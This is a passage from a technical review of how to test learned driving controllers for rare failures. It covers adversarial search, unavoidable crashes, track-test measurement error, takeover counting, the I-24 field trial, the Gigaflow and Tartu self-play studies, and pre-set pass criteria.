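The researchers also trained agents with eight learning algorithms, three for each of the simpler tasks. Agents on the same task tended to fail in the same regions, whichever algorithm had trained them. This gives some support to Uesato and colleagues' assumption that related controllers fail alike. But some isolated failures lay outside those regions, and the method found them only because it spread its tests widely.

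Any study that claims its search finds failures faster should compare it with random testing, using the same definition of failure and the same total budget, including the runs used to train the search program. For a cruise controller, a tester could start with short gaps, high closing speeds and hard braking, as Lin and colleagues' approach suggests. A more elaborate search is worth using only if it outperforms this simple method.

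### Unrealistic traffic and unavoidable crashes

A program rewarded for causing crashes may drive another car into the ego vehicle, which reveals little about the controller. Uesato and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing every track from the ordinary distribution and choosing only which ones to run. This approach is harder to use when the program controls traffic throughout a drive.

*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) subtracts a penalty when the adversary's behaviour departs from normal traffic. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. When the adversary's distribution is q and normal traffic is p, one form of it is

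KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)]

The divergence is the negative of the average log importance weight. It becomes infinite if the adversary does something that never happens in normal traffic. A small divergence shows only that the behaviour is plausible under the traffic model, so a model that leaves out drunk drivers will assign zero probability to a realistic swerve.

Even realistic traffic can cause a crash that no controller could prevent. If a car cuts in 5 m ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower than the ego vehicle, the ego vehicle has to brake at 10 m/s² to avoid hitting it. The cruise-control agent can brake at only 3 m/s², so it would need a gap of nearly 17 m.

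One way to identify these crashes is to replay the scenario with a reference controller that brakes fully as soon as the danger appears. If it avoids the crash, the tested controller could have avoided it too. If the reference controller also crashes, an earlier change of speed or a lane change might still have prevented the crash. Lin and colleagues checked that even the hardest starting conditions in their tests were solvable, so the failures can be attributed to the agents. Giamattei and colleagues describe a method by Calò and colleagues that finds a collision and then looks for different settings of the same driving system that would have prevented it.

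Warner and colleagues classified the nine collisions found by diffusion-based sampling by how hard the truck would have had to brake to avoid them. They called four unavoidable because these required more than 7 m/s², beyond the truck's limit, and attributed the other five to the planner. This division is doubtful because the required braking grows without limit as the gap approaches zero while the truck is still closing on the vehicle ahead. It will therefore exceed 7 m/s² just before impact even when the truck could have avoided the collision by braking earlier. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision, so an earlier response might have prevented some of the four.

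Unavoidable crashes still belong in an estimate of how often the vehicle will crash in service. But the tester should report them separately when judging the controller, because retraining the controller on situations it cannot solve may only teach it to drive too cautiously.

### Missed failure types and failures late in a run

A search program that has found one way to cause a crash often keeps repeating it. In Lin and colleagues' pole task, QD found many failures but missed a separate group at one edge of the range, and the researchers say more tests would probably not have helped. Another method that generates tests with a diffusion model found a failure in the hill task in only one of 20 attempts, although random testing found one after about 2,200 tests on average.

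The number of crashes is therefore a poor measure of how well a search worked. A tester can instead group the crashes by cause, such as a late response to braking or a failure to notice a stopped car, and count the groups. After finding several crashes of one kind, the tester can exclude the conditions that produced them and search again. The plan should always include some random runs, because they do not depend on anyone's idea of where the failures are.

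The drives in these studies were mostly short, so failures that develop over hours need a different test setup. The longest simulated trips in Feng and colleagues' study covered 25 km, which takes less than 17 minutes at 25 m/s.

The tester can save the state at the end of several separate five-hour runs, then start one-minute scenarios from those states in which traffic brakes hard more often. The weights cover only one minute of altered traffic, so they stay manageable, and the result estimates how likely a crash is in the next minute after five hours of normal driving. The number of long runs still limits the result. If a dangerous state develops in one run out of 100, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 saved states contains it, however many scenarios the tester starts from them.

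## Testing on tracks and roads

Most of the runs described so far were simulated. Track and road tests put the frozen controller in a real vehicle, with its delays, tyre slip and sensor errors. These tests are slow and expensive, so testers use them mainly to find common physical faults and to check how well the simulation predicts real driving.

### What a real vehicle adds

In the cruise-control example, the simulated car takes about half a second to respond to a command. If a real car's brakes take 0.3 s longer and the gap is closing at 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by another 1.5 m before the car starts to slow. Tyres can also have too little grip to brake as hard as the controller commands. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, roughly that of packed snow, they can slow a car at no more than 2.9 m/s², just under the controller's strongest braking command.

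*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), which trains a car-following controller, lists mass, air drag, engine output, engine inertia and tyre friction as factors in how a vehicle responds. Simulators often leave some of these out. According to *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), other simulators for its small racing cars lack realistic tyres and actuators (the motors that carry out steering and throttle commands). The study models both and uses domain randomisation, varying the simulated car during training so that the controller can cope with the remaining modelling errors. However, the study assumes perfect knowledge of the car's state, so it does not cover sensor errors.

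In *Research on Adaptive Cruise Control Based on Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested learned cruise controllers on a full-size car and encountered sensor and communication faults on the road. Messages arrived late or not at all, and the lidar, a laser distance sensor, sometimes detected things that were not there. Testers need to know that such faults occur before they can add them to a simulation.

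### Why physical tests provide too little driving

On a 2 km test track, a car averaging 20 m/s would take 5.6 hours to complete 200 laps, or 400 km. If the controller had no failures in that distance, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 7,500 per million kilometres. Lowering that bound to one per million kilometres would require 1.5 million laps without a failure. If a set of tyres lasts 40,000 km, the car would wear out 75 sets. Michigan Engineering estimates that real test cars would need to drive hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles to meet rare dangerous situations repeatedly.

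Two hundred laps are still enough to find common faults. A fault that affects one lap in 50 has a 98% chance of appearing at least once.

### A repeated-lap procedure

The tester first needs a gap measurement that does not depend on the controller's sensor. One option is to put a satellite receiver in each car, measure the distance between the antennas, and subtract the distance from each antenna to the bumper facing the gap. The receivers' clocks have to agree closely, because at 25 m/s an offset of 50 ms shifts the measured gap by 1.25 m. Before the first lap, the tester parks the cars at tape-measured gaps of, say, 5, 20 and 50 m and takes repeated readings at each. The average error shows the bias, and the spread of the readings at each gap shows the random error. Errors can be larger when the cars are moving, so the tester should check some laps with a second instrument.

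A computer drives the lead vehicle according to a script, for example braking at 3 m/s² at the same marker on each lap. The tester also logs the lead vehicle's actual speed, since the vehicle will never follow the script perfectly. For the most dangerous scenarios, a foam dummy can replace the lead vehicle.

If the test has four scripts, the tester can divide the laps into blocks of four and run each script once per block, in random order. If all the hard-braking laps came last, the effects of hard braking would be hard to tell apart from those of hot brakes and worn tyres.

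The plan should include both cold and warm starts. A cold start changes the brakes, tyres, battery and software all at once. To separate the effects of software from those of hardware, the tester can also restart the computer in a warm car, and start a cold car whose computer has been running for hours on external power.

The tester inspects the vehicle at fixed intervals, for example every 20 laps, whatever the results. The tester checks tyre pressure and tread, brake temperature and battery charge, and checks the gap reading against a fixed target. Inspecting only after bad laps would miss faults that were also present on good ones. If the gap reading has shifted, the margins on all laps since the last inspection are doubtful. After a repair, the tester starts a new series of laps.

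The tester also sets the stopping rules before the test begins. Contact or leaving the track ends the series, and a failed inspection or a gap in the log interrupts it. Otherwise the test continues to the planned number of laps. The tester can then compare early and late laps using the trend tests already described.

### False and missed violations

Suppose the true safety margin is 1 m and the gap measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. An error below −1 m (two standard deviations) makes the recorded margin negative, and this happens in 2.3% of readings. At ten readings a second, an hour of faultless driving would produce about 820 false violations, and the lowest recorded margin would be about −1.1 m.

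The same error also hides real violations:

| True margin | Readings below zero | Result |
|---|---|---|
| +1.0 m | 2.3% | 2.3% false violations |
| +0.5 m | 15.9% | 15.9% false violations |
| −0.5 m | 84.1% | 15.9% of violations missed |
| −1.0 m | 97.7% | 2.3% of violations missed |

If the vehicle spends 1% of the hour at a margin of −0.5 m and the rest at +1 m, the log contains about 303 real violation readings and 811 false ones, and misses 57 real ones. Almost three quarters of the recorded violations are therefore false. This share grows as the controller improves, because there are fewer real violations to record.

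Averaging the ten readings in each second reduces the standard deviation to 0.16 m and removes nearly all of these mistakes, if the errors are independent and the violations last longer than a second. Averaging does not remove a constant error, such as one caused by a wrongly entered antenna position.

The tester can also use a stricter threshold, confirming a violation only if a reading is below about −0.8 m. A vehicle exactly at the safe distance then produces a false violation in about 5% of readings, but nearly three quarters of readings taken during a true violation of 0.5 m no longer count. It is best to report violation counts at both thresholds.

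Speed errors matter too, because the safe distance depends on speed. Under the linear rule, an error of 0.1 m/s in the ego vehicle's speed changes the margin by 0.14 m. Under RSS, with the constants used earlier and a speed of 25 m/s, the same error changes the margin by 0.7 m, which is more than the typical error in the gap.

### Counting interventions

When a safety driver or backup controller prevents a collision, the collision count does not include the main controller's mistake. Suppose a controller on its own would cause a collision in 1% of laps, and a backup prevents 98% of these collisions. A test of 1,000 laps then has an 82% chance of recording no collisions, although the controller alone would have crashed about ten times.

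The tester counts the safety driver's takeovers separately from collisions and tries to establish what each one prevented. Suppose a 400 km test has no collisions and 12 takeovers. For each takeover, the tester starts a simulation from the logged gap and speeds, repeats the lead vehicle's recorded motion, and leaves the controller in charge. If three of the 12 replays end in a collision, the estimated collision rate for the controller alone is 7.5 per 1,000 km. Because the simulation may be wrong, the tester should also give the rate if all 12 takeovers had prevented collisions, which is 30 per 1,000 km. Distance driven by the safety driver after a takeover does not count towards the controller's exposure.

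Some drivers take over earlier than others, so the number of takeovers depends partly on the driver. An alarm can make the count more consistent. For the cruise-control agent, it could sound when the required deceleration reaches 3 m/s², the most the agent can command. Unless the lead vehicle speeds up, the agent can no longer avoid contact after that point, so a takeover after the alarm is a clear failure. Earlier takeovers are judgement calls, so testers should count them separately.

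Backup software can intervene without anyone noticing. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) trained a policy to turn at junctions. At each step, a prediction program removes any action that might bring the car too close to another vehicle, and the policy chooses from the rest. They report learning without collisions in simulation, and also tried the policy on a real car at a junction in Mountain View, California. To judge the policy separately from the prediction program, a tester would need to log which actions the program removed and which action the policy would otherwise have chosen.

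### The Interstate 24 test

In November 2022, a research consortium called CIRCLES put about 100 partly automated cars into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to try to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The learned controller ran on Nissan Rogues. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe this in detail in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*.

The learned controller chose two settings on Nissan's adaptive cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap. It did not operate the brakes or throttle, and Nissan's system kept the distance. The developers had removed the distance to the lead vehicle from the inputs so that the controller could run on more types of car. Instead, it received only a signal showing whether a vehicle was within about 80 m.

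Additional software kept the speed setting between 20 and 73 mph, and no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second. Because of the 20 mph minimum, the learned controller could not command a stop. Whenever a car stopped behind stationary traffic, either Nissan's system or the driver had stopped it.

The controller could still affect the safety margin through the gap setting. The three options correspond to time gaps of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 s, or 30, 37.5 and 50 m at 25 m/s. Only the longest satisfies the linear rule from the cruise-control example, which requires 45 m at that speed. A count of violations under that rule would mostly measure how often the controller chose the shorter settings.

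The whole fleet drove 22,752 miles (about 36,600 km) in 1,022 hours over five days, but the learned controller was not in use for much of this. On Monday, most of the cars used Nissan's ordinary cruise control, and on Tuesday, bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. The learned controller ran across the fleet only from Wednesday to Friday and, apart from a ten-car trial, only westbound. Other cars ran different software. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a controller that engineers derived from a mathematical traffic model and used in the same experiment.

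If the four main days had equal mileage and half of it was westbound, the learned controller drove about 14,000 km. Even with no collisions, that distance would only show that the collision rate was below about 220 per million kilometres.

INFORMS (2023), a society for operations research, reports a much larger figure for 16 November alone, when "the system" recorded 143,010 miles and 3,780 hours of driving. A hundred cars can drive at most 2,400 hours in a day, so this total must include other traffic, which roadside cameras were also recording.

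Jang and colleagues list the technical problems day by day. On Monday, in a trial with five cars, the cruise control responded late to commands and the speed setting jumped to 59 mph when a car was fully stopped. On Wednesday, some cars treated eastbound sections of the motorway as westbound, and the server that sent them target speeds was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday the server responded slowly or not at all. They list no problems for Friday.

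Most of these faults were in the software and communications around the neural network, so a simulation of the network alone would have missed them. One early version classified a car as westbound if its latitude was increasing. When the car stood still in traffic, noise in the satellite position could make the latitude appear to fall, and the software then classified the car as not westbound. Engineers fixed such faults during the week, so the test covers several versions of the system.

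The published analysis covers traffic flow and does not give a failure rate for the learned controller. Speeds varied less close behind the automated cars, which suggests that they smoothed the traffic, although Jang and colleagues point out that nobody can know what would have happened without those cars.

### Smaller physical tests

Zhao and colleagues' study is closer to the running example because the learned controller set the car's target speed directly, several times a second, from its distance and speed errors. They compared DDPG, the algorithm behind the cruise-control agent, with the newer soft actor-critic (SAC). A converted electric car followed a human-driven car along a nearly straight 600 m road in Guangzhou, at up to about 40 km/h. The published plots show one run of 30 to 35 seconds per controller. The SAC controller followed the lead car steadily despite the sensor and communication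 faults, but runs this short cannot reveal degradation or a low failure rate.

Small robots and model cars make repeated tests cheaper. In *Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control*, Kalapos, Gór and colleagues (2020) trained policies in simulation to steer a small two-wheeled robot using camera images. They compared a learned policy with a conventional controller and human drivers over five simulated episodes, in which all three stayed on the road for the full 15 seconds. On the real track, they averaged each policy's results over six episodes.

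The policy trained with domain randomisation stayed on the real track for an average of 54 seconds over six episodes, and the policy trained without it averaged 45 seconds over six. If each episode had a limit of 60 seconds, as in the matching simulations, the first policy fell short by 36 seconds in total and must have failed at least once, while the second fell short by 90 seconds and must have failed at least twice. One failure in six against two in six would be no evidence of a difference, and the averages alone do not show whether there were more failures.

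Recent racing studies use model cars a tenth of full size. In *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026), a controller trained in simulation drove a real car without retraining. The study reports average times over ten laps on each of three tracks. These averages were 9.1 to 9.6 seconds, so all 30 laps took less than five minutes. The top speed on these laps was 2 m/s, and the tests at up to 5 m/s covered only a single corner. Even if no lap had a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5% per lap.

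Ten laps per track is more than some similar studies attempt. *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025) used a three-lap time trial, followed by separate overtaking attempts in which a crash counted as a failure. *RLPP* (2025) describes earlier controllers that drove a real car at up to 5 m/s but were not shown completing repeated laps. It also mentions a controller that had to drive more slowly than in training because of steering problems. These tests show that a controller can work on a real vehicle, but they give little evidence of how reliably it works.

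### Checking that simulation predicts the track

The tester checks the simulation by recreating each track lap in it, using the same starting gap and speeds and the lead vehicle's recorded motion, and having the controller drive the simulated ego vehicle. Jang and colleagues did something similar after an earlier road test with four cars, and report that the simulated and real drives differed little.

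Matching averages are not enough. Suppose the tester drives 30 matched laps and records the lowest one-second average margin in each:

| Lowest margin per lap | Simulation | Track |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.0 m | 5.9 m |
| Standard deviation | 1.2 m | 3.2 m |
| 10th percentile | 4.5 m | 1.8 m |
| Laps with a violation | 0 | 2 |

The means are almost the same, but the dangerous laps are missing from the simulation. Measurement error cannot explain this, since even an error of 0.5 m in every lap would raise the simulated standard deviation to only 1.3 m.

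The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common way to compare distributions, would probably miss the problem. It measures the largest gap, at any margin, between the shares of simulated laps and track laps that fall below that margin. With 30 laps of each kind, the gap has to be about 35 percentage points to be significant, and here it would be around 23. Comparing the spreads directly works better, because the variance is seven times as large on the track as in simulation. The tester can then check what the laps with the largest differences between simulation and track have in common, such as hot brakes.

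If the tester adjusts the simulated brake delay or tyre grip to match the track, the tester has to leave some laps out of the adjustment. Agreement between simulation and track on those laps is much stronger evidence that the simulation has improved than agreement on the laps used for the adjustment.

A simulation can be wrong about how much controllers differ and still rank them correctly, which may be enough for choosing between them. The tester needs several controllers to check this, because a random ranking of two would be correct half the time, while a random ranking of five would be correct only once in 120 times.

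Kalapos and colleagues' results show how a measure can fail to rank controllers:

| Policy | Time on road, simulation | Distance, simulation | Time on road, track | Distance, track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With domain randomisation | 60 s | 15.5 m | 54 s | 15.6 m |
| Without it | 60 s | 15.0 m | 45 s | 11.4 m |

Both policies stayed on the road until the time limit in simulation, so time on the road could not distinguish them. Longer or harder simulated episodes might have revealed a difference. The policies ranked in the same order by simulated distance as they did on the track, but the difference in simulation was very small.

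In Zhao and colleagues' simulations, the SAC and DDPG cruise controllers took about equally long to reach the target gap, although SAC matched the lead vehicle's speed 13% to 22% sooner. On the road, SAC quickly brought the gap to within 5 m of its target, while with DDPG the gap was at one point more than 30 m too long. An overlong gap is poor following but not a safety failure. The runs were not matched, because the starting gap varied and a human drove the lead car, so some of the difference may have come from the lead car. Replaying its recorded motion in the simulator with both controllers would have helped show how much.

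## Deciding what a long-run result shows

Long-run tests often produce a single number, such as the average distance between failures. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report that their driving controller, trained in a simulator called Gigaflow, averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of simulated driving, between incidents. To interpret such a number, a reader has to know the test conditions, the amount of driving, and which events the researchers counted.

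### How Gigaflow works

Gigaflow runs 38,400 traffic worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Copies of one neural network control all the road users, from pedestrian-sized agents to large vehicles. The network learns only by driving among its copies, without any recorded human driving. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, so it doesn't have to interpret camera images.

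The reward favours reaching a goal and penalises collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The weights of most of these terms vary at random between agents, so some agents drive cautiously and others will run a red light. Each agent has access only to its own settings. Up to 5% of agents occasionally cannot see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments, so the network also has to learn to cope with bad drivers.

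Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. As in Feng and colleagues' work on dangerous traffic, most of the driving was too uneventful to learn from, and the training program discarded about 80% of it.

### The conditions of the long evaluation

The researchers changed the simulation before measuring the distance between incidents.

| Setting | Training | Long evaluation |
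|---|---|---|
| Time between decisions | 0.3 s | 0.066 s |
| Road users per world | 1 to 150 | 50 |
| Length of each road user | 0.8 to 7 m | 2 to 5.5 m |
| Random disturbances to vehicle motion | yes | none |
| Traffic lights | random timing, some missing | CARLA's default system |
| Weight of the collision penalty | random, 0 to 3 | 3 for every agent |
| Longest episode | 360 s | 600 s |

They also made vehicles appear 10 cm larger on each side to drivers, and set a minimum space between vehicles at the start. Most of these changes make the driving easier. No agent is as small as a pedestrian, and every driver has the strongest possible reason to avoid a collision. The paper does not report whether the inattentive drivers and sudden brakers took part.

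The shorter decision interval matters too. At the top speed of 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 6 m between decisions at the training interval and 1.3 m at the evaluation interval. The 3 million km result applies to a controller that decides 15 times a second, and the same network running more slowly would need its own test.

These choices suit what Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted to demonstrate, traffic that runs for a long time without crashes. They state that the controller would need further work before anyone could make claims about real roads. The evaluation also used a modified version of the training environment, whose eight base maps contain 136 km of road. If it used all eight, its vehicles covered each kilometre about 22,000 times for every incident, so the incident rate is not evidence about unfamiliar roads.

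### Checking the figure

Driving 3 million km in 17.5 years, or about 153,000 hours, means averaging about 20 km/h. This is plausible for city traffic with queues and red lights, and the training totals give almost the same speed. The years and the kilometres are one measurement in two units, so they don't count as separate evidence.

The figure of 17.5 years per incident pools about 920,000 separate ten-minute drives, or about 18,400 worlds with 50 vehicles each. It therefore cannot show whether the failure rate would rise after the first ten minutes. Some kinds of degradation are impossible because the network has no memory, so nothing can build up inside it like the integral in the cruise-control agent. But traffic jams can still build up around a vehicle, and the simulation does not include vehicle wear.

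The text of the paper gives neither the total distance driven in the evaluation nor the number of incidents. Without at least one of these, nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the average. The difference could be large:

| Hypothetical evaluation | Average distance per incident | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million km, 1 incident | 3 million km | 0.5 to 120 million km |
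| 300 million km, 100 incidents | 3 million km | 2.5 to 3.7 million km |

The longer evaluation would have been practical. At the speed Gigaflow reached during training, the same computer would need about two hours of simulation per incident, or about eight days for 100 incidents. The researchers may well have done something similar, in which case one more sentence in the paper would have resolved the question. Both intervals also assume that incidents are independent, which is doubtful when 50 copies share a world.

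It is also unclear whether a collision between two copies of the controller was counted once or twice. If the 50 vehicles in a world drive a total of 3 million km per collision, and every collision involves two of them, then each vehicle has a collision every 1.5 million km of its own driving. If the 3 million km is an average per vehicle, there is one collision for every 6 million km of total driving. The wording describes how far an agent travels before an incident, which suggests a per-vehicle average, but the other reading is possible.

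### Comparison with human drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite two human crash rates. Drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and a study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco found one crash per 24,800 km. Gigaflow's figure is 3.6 times the US distance and about 120 times the San Francisco one. The two human figures differ by a factor of 33, which shows how much a crash rate can depend on where people drive and what counts as a crash.

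Comparing the human and simulated figures makes Gigaflow look worse in some respects, because its incidents include any contact and any departure from the road, however slight, while many minor scrapes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. The comparison also favours Gigaflow, because human drivers face harder conditions. They deal with rain, hidden pedestrians, worn tyres and other people's mistakes, and they have to recognise what they see. Gigaflow's vehicles share the road only with copies of the same controller, and they get the positions of nearby vehicles from the simulator.

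The comparison also depends on whether reliability is measured by time or by distance. If American drivers average 50 km/h, they have one police-reported crash per about 1.9 years of driving time. Gigaflow then looks 9 times better than they do by time and 3.6 times better by distance, because its vehicles move more slowly.

The most serious problem with the comparison may be that the controller drove among copies of itself. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained other controllers by self-play and tested them among copies and among replayed human drivers. A controller trained only by self-play collided in 1.0% of tests among copies and 2.7% among replayed humans. When they added 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training, the collision rate fell to 0.2% among copies but only to 2.0% among replayed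 humans.

Replayed humans do not react, so some of these collisions were unavoidable. Even so, under a standard rule for assigning fault, the controller with the added human data was at fault for collisions in 0.7% of the tests, more than three times its total collision rate among copies. Gigaflow trained with much more varied behaviour than these controllers, so it should depend less on how its copies drive, but a long evaluation among copies cannot show how much less.

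### Simulator faults, unavoidable failures and avoidable failures

A failure count is easier to interpret when the tester knows what caused each failure. A simulator fault is a failure caused by the simulator itself, for example because two vehicles overlapped at the start or the map contained an error. An unavoidable failure is one that no action within the vehicle's limits could have prevented once the danger was visible. All other failures are avoidable.

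The tester looks for simulator faults first, because it makes no sense to ask whether a driver could have avoided an impossible event. The tester then replays the remaining failures with a reference controller to help separate the avoidable ones from the unavoidable. A failure that remains unclear counts as avoidable until someone shows otherwise.

As a controller improves, simulator faults account for a larger share of its recorded failures. Once Gigaflow's controller had become very reliable, rare programming errors caused most of its recorded failures. Most of the remaining road departures came from thin gaps between neighbouring lanes in the map files, some less than a millimetre wide. The researchers repeatedly watched videos of the failures, fixed the errors and retrained the controller. If a simulator records one false collision per million kilometres, even a perfect controller cannot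 average more than a million kilometres between recorded collisions.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give a full breakdown for a different test, in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded Waymo traffic. Their controller drove in 44,097 scenarios of eight seconds each and had 187 collisions. They attributed 104 to unavoidable behaviour by the other vehicles, which followed a simple rule-based model and sometimes swerved straight into the controller's car. In 78, the car was already in a collision when the scenario began, usually with a pedestrian. They judged the remaining five to be at fault and avoidable. The failure rate depends on which collisions the reader counts:

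| Collisions counted | Number | Average driving time per collision |
|---|---|---|
| All | 187 | 31 minutes |
| Without those present at the start | 109 | 54 minutes |
| At fault and avoidable only | 5 | 20 hours |

Even 20 hours is thousands of times shorter than 17.5 years. In the Waymax scenarios, the controller drives on unfamiliar maps, the recorded data contains errors, and other vehicles drive differently from the controller's copies. Both tests presumably use the same network, so most of the gap probably comes from the different conditions.

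Waymax also has a high background rate of recorded failures. It registers collisions in 0.61% of scenarios for the human drivers' own trajectories, compared with 0.43% for the controller. This supports the researchers' view that many of the 187 collisions provide little information about their controller. However, their breakdown leaves out road departures, which also occurred in 0.43% of scenarios, or about 190. The long evaluation counts road departures as incidents, so the researchers should have reviewed them in the same way.

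Who caused a crash and whether the controller could have avoided it are separate questions. If a speeding car hits the ego vehicle from behind, the other driver is at fault, but the ego vehicle might have been able to move out of the way. The tester should record both, because a controller that never causes a crash can still be poor at avoiding the ones that others cause.

### When developers judge their own failures

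Cusumano-Towner and colleagues classified their own controller's collisions, and developers have an interest in blaming something other than the controller. Even an honest developer who has watched a controller drive well for months may look harder for an outside cause when it crashes.

The researchers judged 182 of the 187 collisions unavoidable, which left five avoidable ones. If they were wrong about only five of the 182, the number of avoidable collisions would double. To their credit, they provide videos of all the failures, so others can check their judgements.

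A tester can reduce the bias by writing the classification rules before the test and giving the failures to two reviewers outside the development team who don't know which controller was driving. Mixing in failures from a competing controller helps to check for bias, because unbiased reviewers should excuse similar collisions equally often for both controllers. The tester then reports how often the reviewers disagreed and the failure rate with and without the excused failures.

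A computer can also assign fault by a fixed rule, as in the tests by Cornelisse and colleagues. Under that rule, the controller trained only by self-play was not at fault in about a fifth of its collisions with replayed humans. Gigaflow's developers excused 97% of their controller's collisions. The higher figure does not prove they were lenient, because the tests used different traffic and a better controller causes fewer collisions itself, which raises the share with outside causes.

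### A similar system trained in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia, followed Gigaflow's approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, aiming to eventually drive a real car in their city. They used a different simulator, PufferDrive, and replaced Gigaflow's artificial maps with a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They trained two network designs, Deep Sets and a Transformer, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network.

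Training was also much shorter, with 630 years of driving experience for the Deep Sets network and 57 for the Transformer, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. The researchers varied tyre grip and the response to steering and acceleration commands, and hid these values from the network. They did not penalise driving past a stop line without stopping, because most such lines in Tartu mean "give way".

The table gives average driving scores out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes.

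| Routes | Gigaflow | Tartu, Transformer | Tartu, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 test routes | 93 | 29 | 30 |
| LAV | 99 | 17 | 27 |
| Longest6 | 92 | 23 | 18 |

These scores make the Transformer look worse at avoiding collisions than it was. It hit other vehicles about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it had far more trouble with red lights, stop signs and staying on the route.

The researchers watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations. About 84% came from a difference in rules between the simulators. CARLA penalises a car when the light turns red after it has crossed the stop line, but the training simulator did not. In the other 16%, the controller exploited a gap in its reward. The training simulator penalised crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the controller learned to swing into the oncoming lane, go around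 the end of the line and drive through the junction on red.

They also reviewed 117 stop-sign violations. In 62%, the car had no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, it stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% created dangerous situations.

The most revealing test may be one that produced no collisions. The researchers set up 63 encounters in which two copies of the controller approached a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other on a side road with a give-way line. In 59% of them, the vehicle on the main road let the other go first. Hiding the line from the controllers changed the outcome in only one encounter. The copies reliably avoided each other without following the traffic rules, but a human on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

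### What the Tartu study implies for Gigaflow

The study doesn't refute the figure of 3 million km. Sisask and colleagues did not repeat the long evaluation, and say they were not trying to match Gigaflow's scores. They used smaller networks, less experience, a different map and different rewards, any of which could have made their controllers perform worse. Gigaflow ran very few red lights in CARLA, although its reward for traffic lights appears similar to theirs, and they could not explain the difference.

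Their results show that self-play alone does not guarantee a controller like Gigaflow's. The 3 million km figure therefore applies to one trained controller, or at most to one exact training procedure, and someone who trains a new controller by self-play can't assume it holds for theirs.

The red-light trick also shows a limit of the long evaluation, which counts only collisions and road departures. If a car crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid a red light, its kilometres would still count as safe unless it collided with another car. Such collisions might not happen if the other cars were driven by copies of the same controller that had learned to expect the trick. Nothing suggests that Gigaflow's controller behaved this way, but counting traffic violations in the long evaluation would have helped to rule it out.

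### Setting a pass decision

A tester who has to approve or reject a controller needs the criteria before the results come in. A reasonable set for a long-run test is:

- a target, meaning the highest acceptable failure rate under stated conditions and with a stated definition of failure;
- a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate that does not exceed the target;
- a limit on how often or how deeply the vehicle breaks the safe distance, so that a controller can't pass through luck after many near misses;
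- no adverse trend, meaning that driving late in a run is about as safe as driving early in a run;
- an explanation for every failure, which the tester has confirmed, for example by removing the suspected cause in a replay.

A test may find no significant trend simply because it recorded too few failures, so a better trend criterion requires evidence that any increase is small. For example, the tester can count safe-distance violations in each hour of two-hour runs and require the 95% upper bound on the ratio of second-hour to first-hour violations to stay below 1.5. If the violation rate is constant, about 75 violations in each hour, in total across all runs, give an 80% chance of meeting this requirement.

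Suppose an improved version of the cruise-control agent completes 26,400 two-hour runs at an average of 25 m/s, or 4.75 million km.

| Criterion | Limit set before the test | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | at most 1 per million km, with 95% confidence | 1 collision; upper bound 1.0 per million km | yes |
| Violations deeper than 10 m | at most 50 per million km, with 95% confidence | 168 violations; upper bound 40 per million km | yes |
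| Trend | second-hour rate less than 1.5 times the first-hour rate, with 95% confidence | 88 against 80 violations; upper bound 1.42 | yes |
| Explanations | a confirmed cause for every collision | collision recurs in all ten replays, cause unknown | no |

A controller with an acceptable failure rate has not yet passed if it has a reproducible collision with no known cause. The tester has to keep investigating, because the collision might be far more common on a type of road that the test barely covered. If the cause turns out to be a rare combination of conditions that the test represented fairly, the controller can pass with the collision still counted in its failure rate. If the developers retrain the controller, the new version needs a new test.

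A test can also be inconclusive. With 15 violations in each hour, the upper bound on the ratio would be about 1.8. The tester would need more runs before ruling out a worrying increase, but this result is no reason to call the controller unsafe.

Gigaflow's evaluation was a research demonstration, so it would be unfair to call it a failed approval test. Still, the published results leave most of the decision open under these criteria. The researchers set no target and do not give enough information to calculate a bound. They report no safety margins for the long evaluation and do not compare early and late driving. Their detailed explanations cover the benchmark collisions rather than the incidents behind the 3 million km figure.

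### What to repeat after a change

A new version of a controller can have nearly the same average score as the old one and still fail in scenarios the old one handled. Suppose both versions drive the same 10,000 scenarios. The old one fails in 12 and the new one in 10, but only three of those scenarios are the same. The new version has fixed nine failures and introduced seven. Comparing only the totals would miss this, so the tester should compare the versions scenario by scenario.

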